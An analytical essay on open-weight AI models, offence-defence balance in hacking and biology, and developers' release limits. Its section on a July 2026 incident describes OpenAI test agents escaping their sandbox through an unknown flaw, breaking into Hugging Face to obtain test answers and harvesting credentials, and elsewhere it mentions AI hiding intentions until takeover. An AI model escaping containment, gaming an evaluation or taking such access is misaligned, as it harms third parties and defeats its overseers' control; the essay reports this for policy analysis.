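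Society has a better chance of adapting to biological risks if it starts before a closed model has the full capability. In February 2025, when assessing its Deep Research tool, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner took this as a clear enough forecast to say that the buffer for that capability had already begun. The 22 months from that warning to December 2026 are long enough to introduce DNA screening and buy a lot of masks, but probably not to produce a universal flu vaccine, which researchers have been seeking for decades.

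### Whether small disasters will come first

Scott Alexander thinks people mostly won't prepare, but that this may not matter for misuse. He argues in an Astral Codex Ten essay that the public hates paying to prevent a disaster but demands action as soon as a small one happens. He cites 9/11, COVID and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site. On this view, campaigners should push for early action only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late.

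He thinks waiting is safe enough in the case of hacking, because criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and governments will then ban the models, long before the internet collapses. Bioterrorism frightens him more, but the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks that Wikipedia lists is zero, and most of the usual agents, such as anthrax and ricin, are hard to use on a large scale. He argues that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so somebody's anthrax letters will kill two people instead of one, and governments will panic and ban everything.

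He admits that this sounds callous. He is also making an argument about political tactics to people who worry about AI, and he would be shocked if open models never caused a small disaster. But the argument gives supporters of open weights a reason to think a mistake would be survivable. It depends on four premises: harm rises gradually, somebody attempts an attack at each stage, governments react in time, and a ban still works after developers have published the weights.

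The first premise became less plausible in April 2026. AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, and it counts the gains made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it has seen. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in developing attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Open models also made a jump. K3 was well behind the strongest closed models when UK AISI / CAISI tested it, but Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro only 100 days after K3's.

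A seven-month jump is still much smaller than the one that would give Alexander reason to fear. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking capabilities double every four months, down from eight. If the effectiveness of attacks doubled at the same rate, nine doublings would take three years, and a jump like the one in April would skip fewer than two of them. But damage may not increase smoothly with capability. A model that fails at the last step of making a pathogen may cause no deaths, while a slightly better one may cause thousands.

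Alexander says the strongest objection to his argument is that attacks are rare. If AI improves quickly, there may be no attack between the point where AI doubles an attack's effect and the point where it multiplies that effect by a thousand. The table uses invented rates to show the chance of this if attempts happen at random.

| Average attempts a year | No attempt in three years | No attempt in one year |
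|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22% | 61% |
| 1 | 5% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 14% |

Alexander expects AI to make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and the table shows why greater frequency would help his argument. But an attempt only serves as a warning if people notice it and connect it with AI. Most past attacks killed nobody, and when someone uses an open model on a private computer, no provider has records of the conversation. If there were one attempt a year and only one in five alarmed a government, there would be a 55% chance of no useful warning in three years. Alexander also replies that hacking alone will get people's attention. That attention could lead governments to restrict open models in general, but it would not give them vaccines.

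Governments can move fast. The Five Eyes agencies issued the call to action that Uren discussed less than three months after the Mythos announcement, without waiting for a disaster, and the American order against Fable 5 came three days after its release. But the agencies' warning didn't fix any software, and Anthropic thought the order was a mistake. Stockpiling masks also takes longer than issuing a ban, which a government can do in an evening.

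Even a well-judged ban would come too late for the model that caused the alarm, because nobody can withdraw the copies. That is tolerable if harm rises gradually, since the copies in circulation are only slightly dangerous and the ban stops the next, worse model. But if harm jumps, the first disaster may come from a model that is already very dangerous, and the ban would only prevent something worse. Harm could also jump if, as Toner worries, new techniques suddenly make existing models better at hacking. The ban would also have to bind Chinese developers.

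### Resilience instead of restriction

Sayash Kapoor, who led the 2024 work on marginal risk, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton would rather build resilience before a disaster than wait for one. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare today's models with fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. For years, fuzzers have been far better than unaided humans at finding some flaws, and anyone can download them. Defenders adopted them, and software became safer. Kapoor is a senior fellow at Mozilla, which campaigns for open models.

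This is the best historical evidence that society can learn to cope through exposure, and Kapoor and Narayanan are candid about the harm done along the way. Early internet worms did billions of dollars of damage, and 15-year-olds took down major shopping sites and search engines. Companies then started paying people who reported flaws, built safer browsers and patched their software faster. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government action might have reduced the harm in the meantime. They also don't expect the transition to AI to go smoothly by default, and they single out schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended.

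For biology, it recommends making the later stages of an attack harder, since an attacker who knows how to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can track dangerous materials, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and ask trusted experts to try to get round these controls. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI, so the money isn't wasted if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. The history of fuzzers is less reassuring for biology, because a software company can send the same fix to millions of machines overnight, and there is no equivalent for people who have caught a virus.

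Kapoor and Narayanan also think restriction is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. One discovery that made powerful models much cheaper to train could break it, leaving a society that had relied on restriction with few other defences. This is a strong argument against using restriction as a substitute for resilience, but a much weaker one against a delay that gives people time to build resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders time.

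The plan's inventors acknowledge that resilience needs laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they call the American government's record on it underwhelming. Officials find it easier to restrict a few AI companies than to improve security in thousands of hospitals. A developer deciding whether to publish a model therefore has to look at the defences that exist on the day of release, rather than the better ones a competent government could have built.

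### When preparation isn't enough

Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work, even against misuse. The buffer may be too short, or changing how the operators of power grids and water systems handle security may be extremely hard. Toner is most pessimistic about a world in which several new threats arrive within a few years, along with an economic upheaval and a geopolitical crisis. The same defenders may also have to deal with several threats at once. If 100 specialists need four months to secure a country's hospitals and another four to secure its power stations, they can finish either job within a five-month buffer, but not both.

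Toner limits the argument to people misusing AI. Societies have long experience of new technologies that give criminals more powerful tools, but no experience of machines more capable than people. Alexander makes the same distinction. He expects an AI that wanted to take over to hide its intentions until it could succeed, so there might be no small disaster to learn from. He also thinks the research needed to prevent a takeover could take years.

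Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a slower form of loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make them better or faster. They suggest requiring human approval for the most serious decisions, checking the systems' work, and removing systems that do harm. These measures could help while people can still see what the systems are doing and overrule them. They offer much less protection against a system that hides its abilities until it acts, because the first clear warning would come too late for defenders to prepare.

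## The claim that open access helps defenders more than attackers

Patches, masks and DNA screening protect people whether or not the defenders have the attackers' model. Some supporters of open weights argue that publishing a strong model is itself a form of defence, because defenders will gain more from it than attackers. If they are right, the marginal harm M(c) could shrink or even turn negative as models improve, and the most capable models would be the best ones to publish.

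### What each side claims

NVIDIA's open letter argues that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Zuckerberg makes a stronger claim in Meta's August essay. He argues that if only one person had a "cybersecurity superintelligence", that person could probably break into almost any system. If everyone had one, he says, every system would become more secure than it is today, because the same AI would be finding and repairing weaknesses everywhere.

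The letter's argument doesn't establish Zuckerberg's conclusion. A company attacked with a strong model is better off with a strong model of its own, but it might be even safer if neither side had one.

The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, own far more chips, and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Saxe also thinks defenders have more to gain, because AI adds little to what skilled teams of attackers can do when they can already get into almost any organisation, while defenders are losing and have good reason to adopt new tools quickly.

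These are good points, but they support wide access to closed models better than they support open weights. Saxe accepts that attackers can make an open model more useful to them than a closed one by removing its safeguards and training it further. Saxe also accepts that attackers avoid closed models because the providers watch for abuse. If so, a monitored closed model would favour defenders more than an open one would. Saxe wants more open releases on the grounds that American companies would take a big risk by abandoning the market for open models. The remark about skilled teams also leaves out unskilled attackers, who may gain the most.

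In Anthropic's reply, Amodei rejects the letter's claim. He thinks it "at least as likely" that broad access will help attackers more, especially in biology, and he wants models tested before release to settle the question. Anthropic sells restricted access to its strongest hacking model, so it has a stake in the answer. Testing can settle only part of the question, because a laboratory can measure how well a model attacks a network but not how quickly thousands of hospitals will install the patches the model helps write.

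The answer also depends on what people mean by the offence-defence balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several meanings, including what each side has to spend, how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do. If AI made attacks ten times as common but each one a tenth as damaging, people could reasonably disagree about which side it had helped. The paper suggests that it is more useful to ask how to push the balance towards defence than which side it favours now. However, a developer deciding whether to publish a model still needs to know which way the release would push the balance.

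### More ability helps attackers first, then defenders

The best-known theory of how growing capabilities affect the balance between attackers and defenders comes from *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019), which examines what happens when both sides become more capable at the same rate. Many earlier writers treated the balance as a fixed ratio, so that if an attacker needed to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spent $1 million, $6 million would beat a defender who spent $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe argued that the ratio can change as both sides grow.

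Their simplest example is an army guarding a border. With few soldiers on each side, the defender has to leave gaps, and the attacker can concentrate on one. If both armies grow, the attacker can at first push larger forces through the gaps. Eventually the defender has enough soldiers to hold the whole line, and the attacker's chances fall because holding a position is easier than storming it.

They found the same pattern in hacking. An attacker wants "zero days", flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and measure each side's effort by the number it expects to find, A for the attacker and D for the defender. The expected number of zero days is then

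S = min(N, A) × (N - min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the second is the share that the defender misses. If each side independently finds the same share p of the flaws, the formula becomes

S = N × p × (1 - p)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the defenders will have found about one of the attackers' ten, leaving about nine that the attackers can exploit. If each side finds half, the attackers can exploit about 25. If each finds 99%, they can exploit about one. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern, in which equal gains help attackers at first and defenders later, offensive-then-defensive scaling.

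Under this model, Amodei and Zuckerberg could both be right, but about AI models of different strength. An improvement that raises p from 10% to 50% for both sides helps attackers, and one that raises it from 50% to 99% helps defenders. But nobody knows what p is for real software, and it surely varies. A heavily checked program such as curl may already be past the peak, while a hospital's custom booking system that nobody has examined closely may be well short of it.

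Counting flaws can also understate the risk when both sides find nearly all of them, because attackers sometimes need only one. If both sides find 99%, the attackers hold one flaw on average, and there is still about a 63% chance that they hold at least one.

### Fixes that nobody installs

The formula assumes that a flaw is harmless once a defender has found it. If users install patches for only 70% of the flaws that defenders find, the number left for attackers becomes

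S = N × p × (1 - 0.7p)

A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes, so the last column of the table assumes that attackers learn about every flaw that defenders have found but users haven't patched.

| Share of flaws each side finds | All found flaws patched | 70% patched | 70% patched, and attackers learn of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| 50% | 25 | 33 | 40 |
| 99% | 1 | 30 | 31 |

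More capable models help defence only if people deploy the fixes. Very capable models leave attackers with almost no usable flaws when patching is perfect, but with 70% patching, attackers end up with more than three times as many as they started with.

If users patch a share f of the flaws that defenders find, the number of unpatched flaws that attackers have found rises until each side finds a share 1/(2f) of all flaws, then falls. For f = 0.7, that peak comes at about 71%. If f is a half or less, every improvement in the model helps attackers. For attackers to have fewer unpatched flaws when each side finds 99% of all flaws than when each finds 10%, users have to patch about 92% of what defenders find. By early November, open-source maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported, though some of the reports were mistaken.

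Real software also keeps acquiring new flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models a company whose programmers add flaws while AI finds them and staff repair them. If the programmers add 20 flaws a month and the AI finds them all, but the staff can repair only 15, the backlog grows by five a month, and finding flaws faster would not slow its growth. Too many reports can also make the staff worse at choosing what to fix first, so they repair trivial flaws while a dangerous one remains.

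Faghani simulated 260 connected systems using invented settings and found that faster discovery alone raised the risk. In networks with a few heavily connected hubs and discovery running at eight times its normal speed, doubling repair capacity cut an index of compromised systems to 0.66, while weakening the connections between systems by 60% cut it only to 0.83. The paper's summary claims that separating systems can work better than faster repair, but in this comparison the added repair capacity worked better.

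Slow discovery of flaws, like slow repair, can hold defenders back. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models the number of attackers working on a flaw as growing for as long as it stays unpatched. In one of its scenarios, patching speeds up enough, but defenders still fall behind because they don't find flaws as fast as the number of attackers grows.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment in which an open model, GLM-5.3, exploited the delay in delivering Firefox security fixes. Mozilla publishes the code of these fixes before the updated browser reaches users. From that code, GLM-5.3 worked out what was wrong and built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. It succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing.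 The fastest took 12 hours, at a time when Firefox was shipping updates every week.

Setting up and testing the Firefox attacks cost more than $100,000, and similar spending on Chrome produced no working attack. The most recent Firefox attacks also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since patched. Lambert adds that a criminal would still have to put such a page online and get people to visit it. Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance between attack and defence, but they do show that a fix can help attackers before it has protected anyone.

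Garfinkel and Dafoe found that attackers do worse when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they thought automated tools might increase this overlap. Publishing a model could increase it further, since attackers and defenders would be searching with the same tool. If both sides found exactly the same flaws and users patched them all, attackers would have none left to exploit. If users patched only 70%, attackers would have 3, 15 and 30 left in the three rows of the table. Overlap therefore helps defenders a lot in the middle of the range and hardly at all at the end.

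A published model may also be better at defensive work than at attacks. In August, Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Zhipu's figures for GLM-5.3. The model scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at 83.8%, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, where Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. This mix of skills suits defenders, who mostly need to find flaws, better than attackers, who also need to exploit them, although GLM-5.3 was still able to break into Firefox.

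### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI (2026) says it reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block dangerous requests to measure the most the models could do. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, got online, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

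The agents got into Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dataset exploited two weaknesses in how the site processes data and ran the agents' code on one of the company's machines. The agents then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and counts 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

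Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out real alarms, detected the intrusion. The staff then had to use a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the agents had done. They first tried leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. But this required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked many of the requests because, as Hugging Face put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". So the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the credentials in the log left the company's systems.

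Supporters of open models quickly cited the case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, said that they let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission", as Forlini reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026). Zuckerberg's essay overstates the models' role by citing Hugging Face as a company that used them to patch vulnerabilities. The company did close the holes, but in its disclosure it credits GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the log.

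The incident is strong evidence for the narrower claim that safeguards on a closed model can shut out an honest defender during an emergency, and that a local model can then save days. Hugging Face advises having one tested and ready beforehand, which seems sensible for any company that can afford the hardware.

The case provides much less evidence about whether open access helps defenders more than attackers, because the attackers were closed models that their own developer had stripped of safeguards. Open weights played no known part in the attack, so the case shows a benefit of open models but doesn't test their harms. A criminal could have run GLM-5.2 just as easily as Hugging Face did.

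The defenders also did not need a frontier model. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse an attack by stronger models, although it had scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench. This supports having a competent open model, which defenders already had, more than it supports releasing the next, more dangerous one.

The attack was also unusually mild. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that every destructive command the agents sent to a cloud service was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. If an attacker had set out to wipe the company's systems over the weekend, even a quick analysis of the log might have come too late.

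OpenAI runs a trusted-access programme that gives approved security teams fuller use of its models, and it added Hugging Face after the attack. If Hugging Face had been in the programme beforehand, it might not have needed an open model, though it would have had to send the stolen credentials to OpenAI. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, used the incident to argue that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese ones perform freely. That is an argument for looser safeguards on closed models, but Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

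### Who gets left out of vetted access

Vetted access is meant to give defenders the model and keep it from attackers, a case Zuckerberg's comparison leaves out. If a program has N flaws, attackers find a share a of them, and defenders find and patch a share d, then attackers are left with N × a × (1 - d) flaws. The table applies this formula to the program with 100 flaws and assumes that a better model raises the share its user can find from 10% to 50%.

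| Who has the better model | Flaws left for attackers |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 |
| Both sides | 25 |
| Only the defenders | 5 |
| Only the attackers | 45 |

Giving the model only to defenders is the best of the four cases, but an access programme has to decide who counts as a defender. Software whose maintainer doesn't qualify stays in the first row, with nine flaws, until attackers get the model through theft, a jailbreak or a rival's open release. It then drops to the last row, with 45 flaws, which open weights would reduce to 25. The people outside the programme therefore have the most to lose if the restriction fails, and they would then have the strongest claim to an open model.

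The defenders left out of restricted-access programmes are rarely large companies. Zhipu, which reserved some of GLM-5.3's hacking functions for verified users, argued that advanced defensive tools should reach open-source developers and smaller security teams, according to Baptista and Chen. A volunteer who maintains code used by millions may have no employer to vouch for them. Foreign researchers can be excluded for political reasons, as the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that shared access to open AI matters for protecting voting systems and the computers that pay out benefits. However, Lane doesn't trust Meta's motives and wants support for open AI beyond such companies (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

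Many other organisations are held back by a lack of investment in security rather than a lack of permission. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) looks at "trailing-edge" organisations, which are slow to adopt new defences, and notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result helps only defenders who invest. A clinic with no security staff, for example, could download GLM-5.3 and be no safer.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI agents will make niche and custom-built systems worth attacking, because breaking into each one used to take too much work. Nobody would spend $20,000 of an expert's time to steal $5,000 from a small firm, but the same break-in would be profitable at $1,000. The paper also argues that defenders should have hacking agents so that they can attack their own systems first. Zuckerberg likewise says that giving people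 hacking tools is how society secures the "long tail" of systems. But this requires someone to look after each of those systems, which is often not the case.

### Many eyes on code and on weights

Zuckerberg and the letter's signatories also appeal to the history of open-source software. Programmers often say that with enough people reading the code, somebody will spot every bug. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises the legal scholar Peter Swire's explanation that publishing code tends to help defenders because its flaws are hard to keep secret anyway, and because learning about them prompts programmers to fix them. An army, by contrast, doesn't publish a map of its land mines, since outsiders have little to teach it about them.

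Even for software, the evidence is mixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe called the research inconclusive on whether publishing source code favours attackers or defenders, and Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD that had been in public code for 27 years.

Swire's explanation applies less well to model weights, because nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a trillion numbers the way a programmer can find a fault by reading code. Researchers can look for flaws in a model's answers even when the model is closed, although having the weights helps them find hidden behaviour and test new safeguards.

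The bigger difference is whether users want the repair. Someone who runs a browser gains by installing a security patch, but someone who uses a model to attack other people does not want it fixed. If researchers discover that an open model will help build a weapon and the developer publishes a safer version, the attacker keeps the old one. The reasoning applies better when the flaw hurts the model's own user, as when a hidden instruction in an email makes an AI assistant leak the user's files. Users then want the improved version, and having more people examine the weights can help produce it.

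### Why biology is different

In software, attackers and defenders can use the same skill to search the same code for flaws, and patching a flaw makes the attacker's discovery of it worthless. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result depends on this, and on defenders being able, with enough effort, to cover every weak point.

They give missile defence as a case where the second condition probably fails. Suppose each defensive missile has a 90% chance of stopping the attacking missile it is aimed at. With ten missiles on each side, one attacking missile gets through on average, and with 100 on each side, ten do. The defender can't build a solid wall of missiles, because they would get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

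Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens for later work, but both conditions look doubtful there. Knowing how to make a virus doesn't protect anybody from it, and nobody can close every weakness in the human body in advance. In an example from *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), a defender with a very capable model for predicting the shapes of proteins may still not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

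Attackers and defenders also work at different speeds. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years. A better model might shorten the search for a vaccine, but it would do much less to speed up production. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI may increase it. A single study is weak evidence, though, and the report says AI's effects on the balance are sometimes unpredictable.

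Zuckerberg is more cautious about harmful compounds than about hacking, saying the subject calls for "additional humility" because there are few precedents. He observes that people have been able to make such compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because it is less profitable than cybercrime. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary criminals, but not about someone who wants to kill many people and until now hasn't known how. He would change course if harmful examples began to appear, but that would be too late for any weights already published.

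For the rest, he proposes limiting the physical production and distribution of harmful materials and approving new treatments faster. Both could help even if no one publishes a model's weights.

Restricting access to a model also leaves out fewer defenders in biology than in software. Millions of people write and maintain software, and any of them may need to find a flaw in it. Far fewer people develop vaccines or run public health laboratories, and most of them work for institutions that a model developer can check. Some researchers at small or little-known laboratories would still miss out.

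## Where supporters of open weights draw a line

Supporters of open weights have put several limits on their own case, including Zuckerberg's promise to change course on biology if harmful examples appear. The companies that signed NVIDIA's July letter accept that open models carry "real and distinct risks", but they have given quite different reasons to keep a particular model closed. Their limits, and those of other supporters, fall into four kinds.

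| Kind of limit | Example | When the developer applies it |
|---|---|---|
| A capability found in testing | Meta publishes a model only if it meets the thresholds in the company's safety framework | Before release |
| Harm already observed | Zuckerberg would adjust Meta's approach to biology if harmful examples emerged | After release |
| A minimum lag behind closed models | Lambert welcomed a delay of 6 to 18 months | Before release |
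| Conditions such as delay or safeguards | Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it did safety work | Before release, though safeguards also have to last afterwards |

Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a limit that comes into force after release protects people only from later models.

### Whether each limit can work in advance

A developer can apply a capability limit before releasing the weights, which is useful because nobody can reverse the release. For the same reason, the test has to be stricter than it would be for a closed model, which a company could withdraw after a mistake. If a test wrongly passes 5% of dangerous models and 12 dangerous models are tested, there is a 46% chance that at least one gets through.

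The limit also has to allow for what other people may do with the weights. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into attacks. About two months later GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, although Zhipu had started from the same base model and only given it more post-training. If Zhipu had set a limit of 40%, it could have published GLM-5.2 with a seemingly comfortable margin, and a developer who downloaded the weights would have had most of what they needed to go well past the limit. Few attackers could match Zhipu's training, which used a large collection of simulated workplaces, some built by AI agents. Still, a gain of 30 points in two months suggests that a safe margin is much wider than the few points that usually separate one model from the next.

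Some developers compare a new model with existing ones instead of using a fixed level. Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models and sells a service for customising them, did this before releasing its Inkling model. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published by Thinking Machines, explains that the company mainly asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that Inkling probably would not add such risk.

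The company calls this kind of finding important but not sufficient. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing dangers easier to exploit. This is sensible, because a model can help more attackers without being more capable than its rivals. But a limit set by comparison with other models rises each time a more dangerous one is released.

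Waiting for harm means the model that causes it is already out, and several others may be out by the time anyone reacts. Moonshot published the weights of K3 and K3.1 Pro 100 days apart. If a harm took a year to appear and be traced to one model, a company publishing at that rate would have released three more. Waiting may be tolerable for fraud, which usually starts small and leaves victims who can report it, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model can help somebody start an epidemic.

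If Lambert's delay of 6 to 18 months were made a rule, developers could publish a model's weights only after closed models had had the same abilities for at least six months. The rule could be applied before a model's release, because people would already have seen what a similar closed model could do, and governments could set the delay to suit the defence they needed. In Interconnects, however, Lambert was describing how quickly open developers followed closed ones, and nobody had agreed to keep to that pace. K3.1 Pro followed Mythos 5 by just under five months, so a six-month rule would have held back its weights for another five weeks.

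The most common conditions supporters set for releasing weights are delay and safeguards, often combined in a staged release. Thinking Machines proposes that a developer first offer access that it monitors, fine-tuning on its own machines, and access for vetted defenders. The developer would then widen access in steps, each time choosing "the most open option the evidence supports". A model too risky to publish now could become safe enough later as defences improve. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the setting in which people will use the model. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, many experts favour staged release.

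The plan is attractive because every stage except the last is reversible. But monitored access only shows how people use a model while its safeguards are on and they could lose their accounts. Publishing the weights ends the monitoring and lets people remove the safeguards. A year of monitored access without incident is therefore weak evidence that publication is safe, and the developer needs to test what a determined person could turn the weights into. Thinking Machines also acknowledges that defenders need access to capable models to prepare, but that each expansion of access lets in more people who might misuse them.

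Safeguards built into the weights would help with the final step if they lasted. Newsroom America reports that, according to a recent preprint, no current method withstands every attempt to tamper with it. A developer can reasonably require safeguards to survive tampering before it publishes a model, but for a sufficiently dangerous model, that requirement would currently rule out publication.

### Meta's changing position

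Meta has used nearly all of these limits at some point. In 2024, when it was the leading American publisher of large open models, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". The same year, he said on a podcast that it might not be safe to publish models after a significant change in what AI could do, according to *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025). This was a vague capability limit, since nearly every new generation of models changes significantly in some way.

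Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set out a procedure for deciding when a model was too dangerous to release or keep developing. Meta would test how much a model would help someone carry out any of a list of catastrophic scenarios involving hacking and chemical or biological weapons. If the model would bring someone significantly closer to carrying one out, Meta would keep it inside the company until safeguards had reduced the risk. If the model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it.

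This was much more precise than the podcast remark, and it meant Meta would decide before releasing a model. But a model does not uniquely enable an attack if another open model already enables it. The strictest part of Meta's limit could therefore loosen whenever a rival released a dangerous open model.

In a short essay published on 30 July 2025, *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that he wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence as widely as possible, but expected it to raise new safety concerns. He said Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The sentence drew attention because it came from the industry's best-known supporter of open models. It committed Meta to less than Meta's framework already did, because a promise to be careful doesn't rule out releasing any particular model.

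In spring 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark and kept its weights private, citing safety concerns, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026). Zuckerberg's August essay treats hacking differently from biological and chemical risks. On hacking, he argues against withholding any capabilities in the long run. In the meantime, he wants companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models so that officials can secure critical systems before the public gets the final version. On biology and chemistry, he says companies should keep reducing the risks in their models and adjust "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge."

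So Meta doesn't plan to wait passively for an attack. But the essay doesn't specify what size or type of harm would count as an example, or exactly what Meta would do in response. People could easily disagree about whether a failed attack counts, or whether the attacker could have done the same without AI.

In Meta's essay, Zuckerberg also ties the timing of releases to geopolitics. He thinks that taking more time over new risks might lead to safer solutions if American companies were more than a few months ahead of foreign ones, but that otherwise delaying a release by even a month could give up the lead. However, a model that could help make a pathogen would be just as dangerous whether a rival was two weeks or a year behind, although a delay could achieve less if the lead was short.

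Meta also gave its independent directors power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. That is a real check if the directors are willing to say no to Zuckerberg, who acknowledges in the essay that he controls the company.

What Meta released afterwards gives a better idea of its limit than the essay does:

- On 10 August, the day of the essay, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that can run on a computer with one graphics card.
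- On 2 September, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights, as Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported.
- On 12 October it launched its most capable models in Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), offering them through an interface that it controls.
- On 15 October it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion weights.

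Meta therefore publishes its second-best models and sells access to its best. In *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Kitson (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said that for security and performance reasons Meta generally doesn't publish its most advanced technology. Kitson contrasts this with Zuckerberg's recent podcast remark that it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret. Meta's practice conflicts only partly with that remark, because customers can use Muse Wonder, and Zuckerberg's essay mainly warns about laboratories that train powerful models and let nobody else use them.

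Muse Spark Open is the clearest case of Meta applying a capability limit before release. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) reports that the company tested the model for the most severe risks under a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and that the model met the thresholds for release. Meta also gave it extra safety training, which may discourage casual misuse, though someone with the weights can try to undo it. Meta published detailed results with the model and said a full evaluation report would follow "soon". That delay would matter little for a closed model, but it matters for open weights because any outsider who found a serious mistake in the full report would find it after copies had spread.

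### GLM-5.3

Zhipu had to decide what to do with GLM-5.3, a model whose hacking ability was closer to the frontier than that of any earlier open model. It announced the model on 14 August 2026 and published its own test results comparing it with Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported the figures.

| Zhipu's tests | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
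| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 also gained less from extra time than Mythos 5. In the last four hours of the six-hour test, it completed another 25 tasks, while Mythos 5 completed another 66.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter from DeepLearning.AI, which sells online AI courses, suggests that Zhipu deliberately trained the model to find flaws but did not intend to make it so much better at exploiting them. According to the newsletter, the model more than doubled its predecessor's score for exploiting flaws because its training rewarded successful exploits. If that is right, a developer can cross its own limit by accident, and forecasting a model's abilities can't replace testing the finished model.

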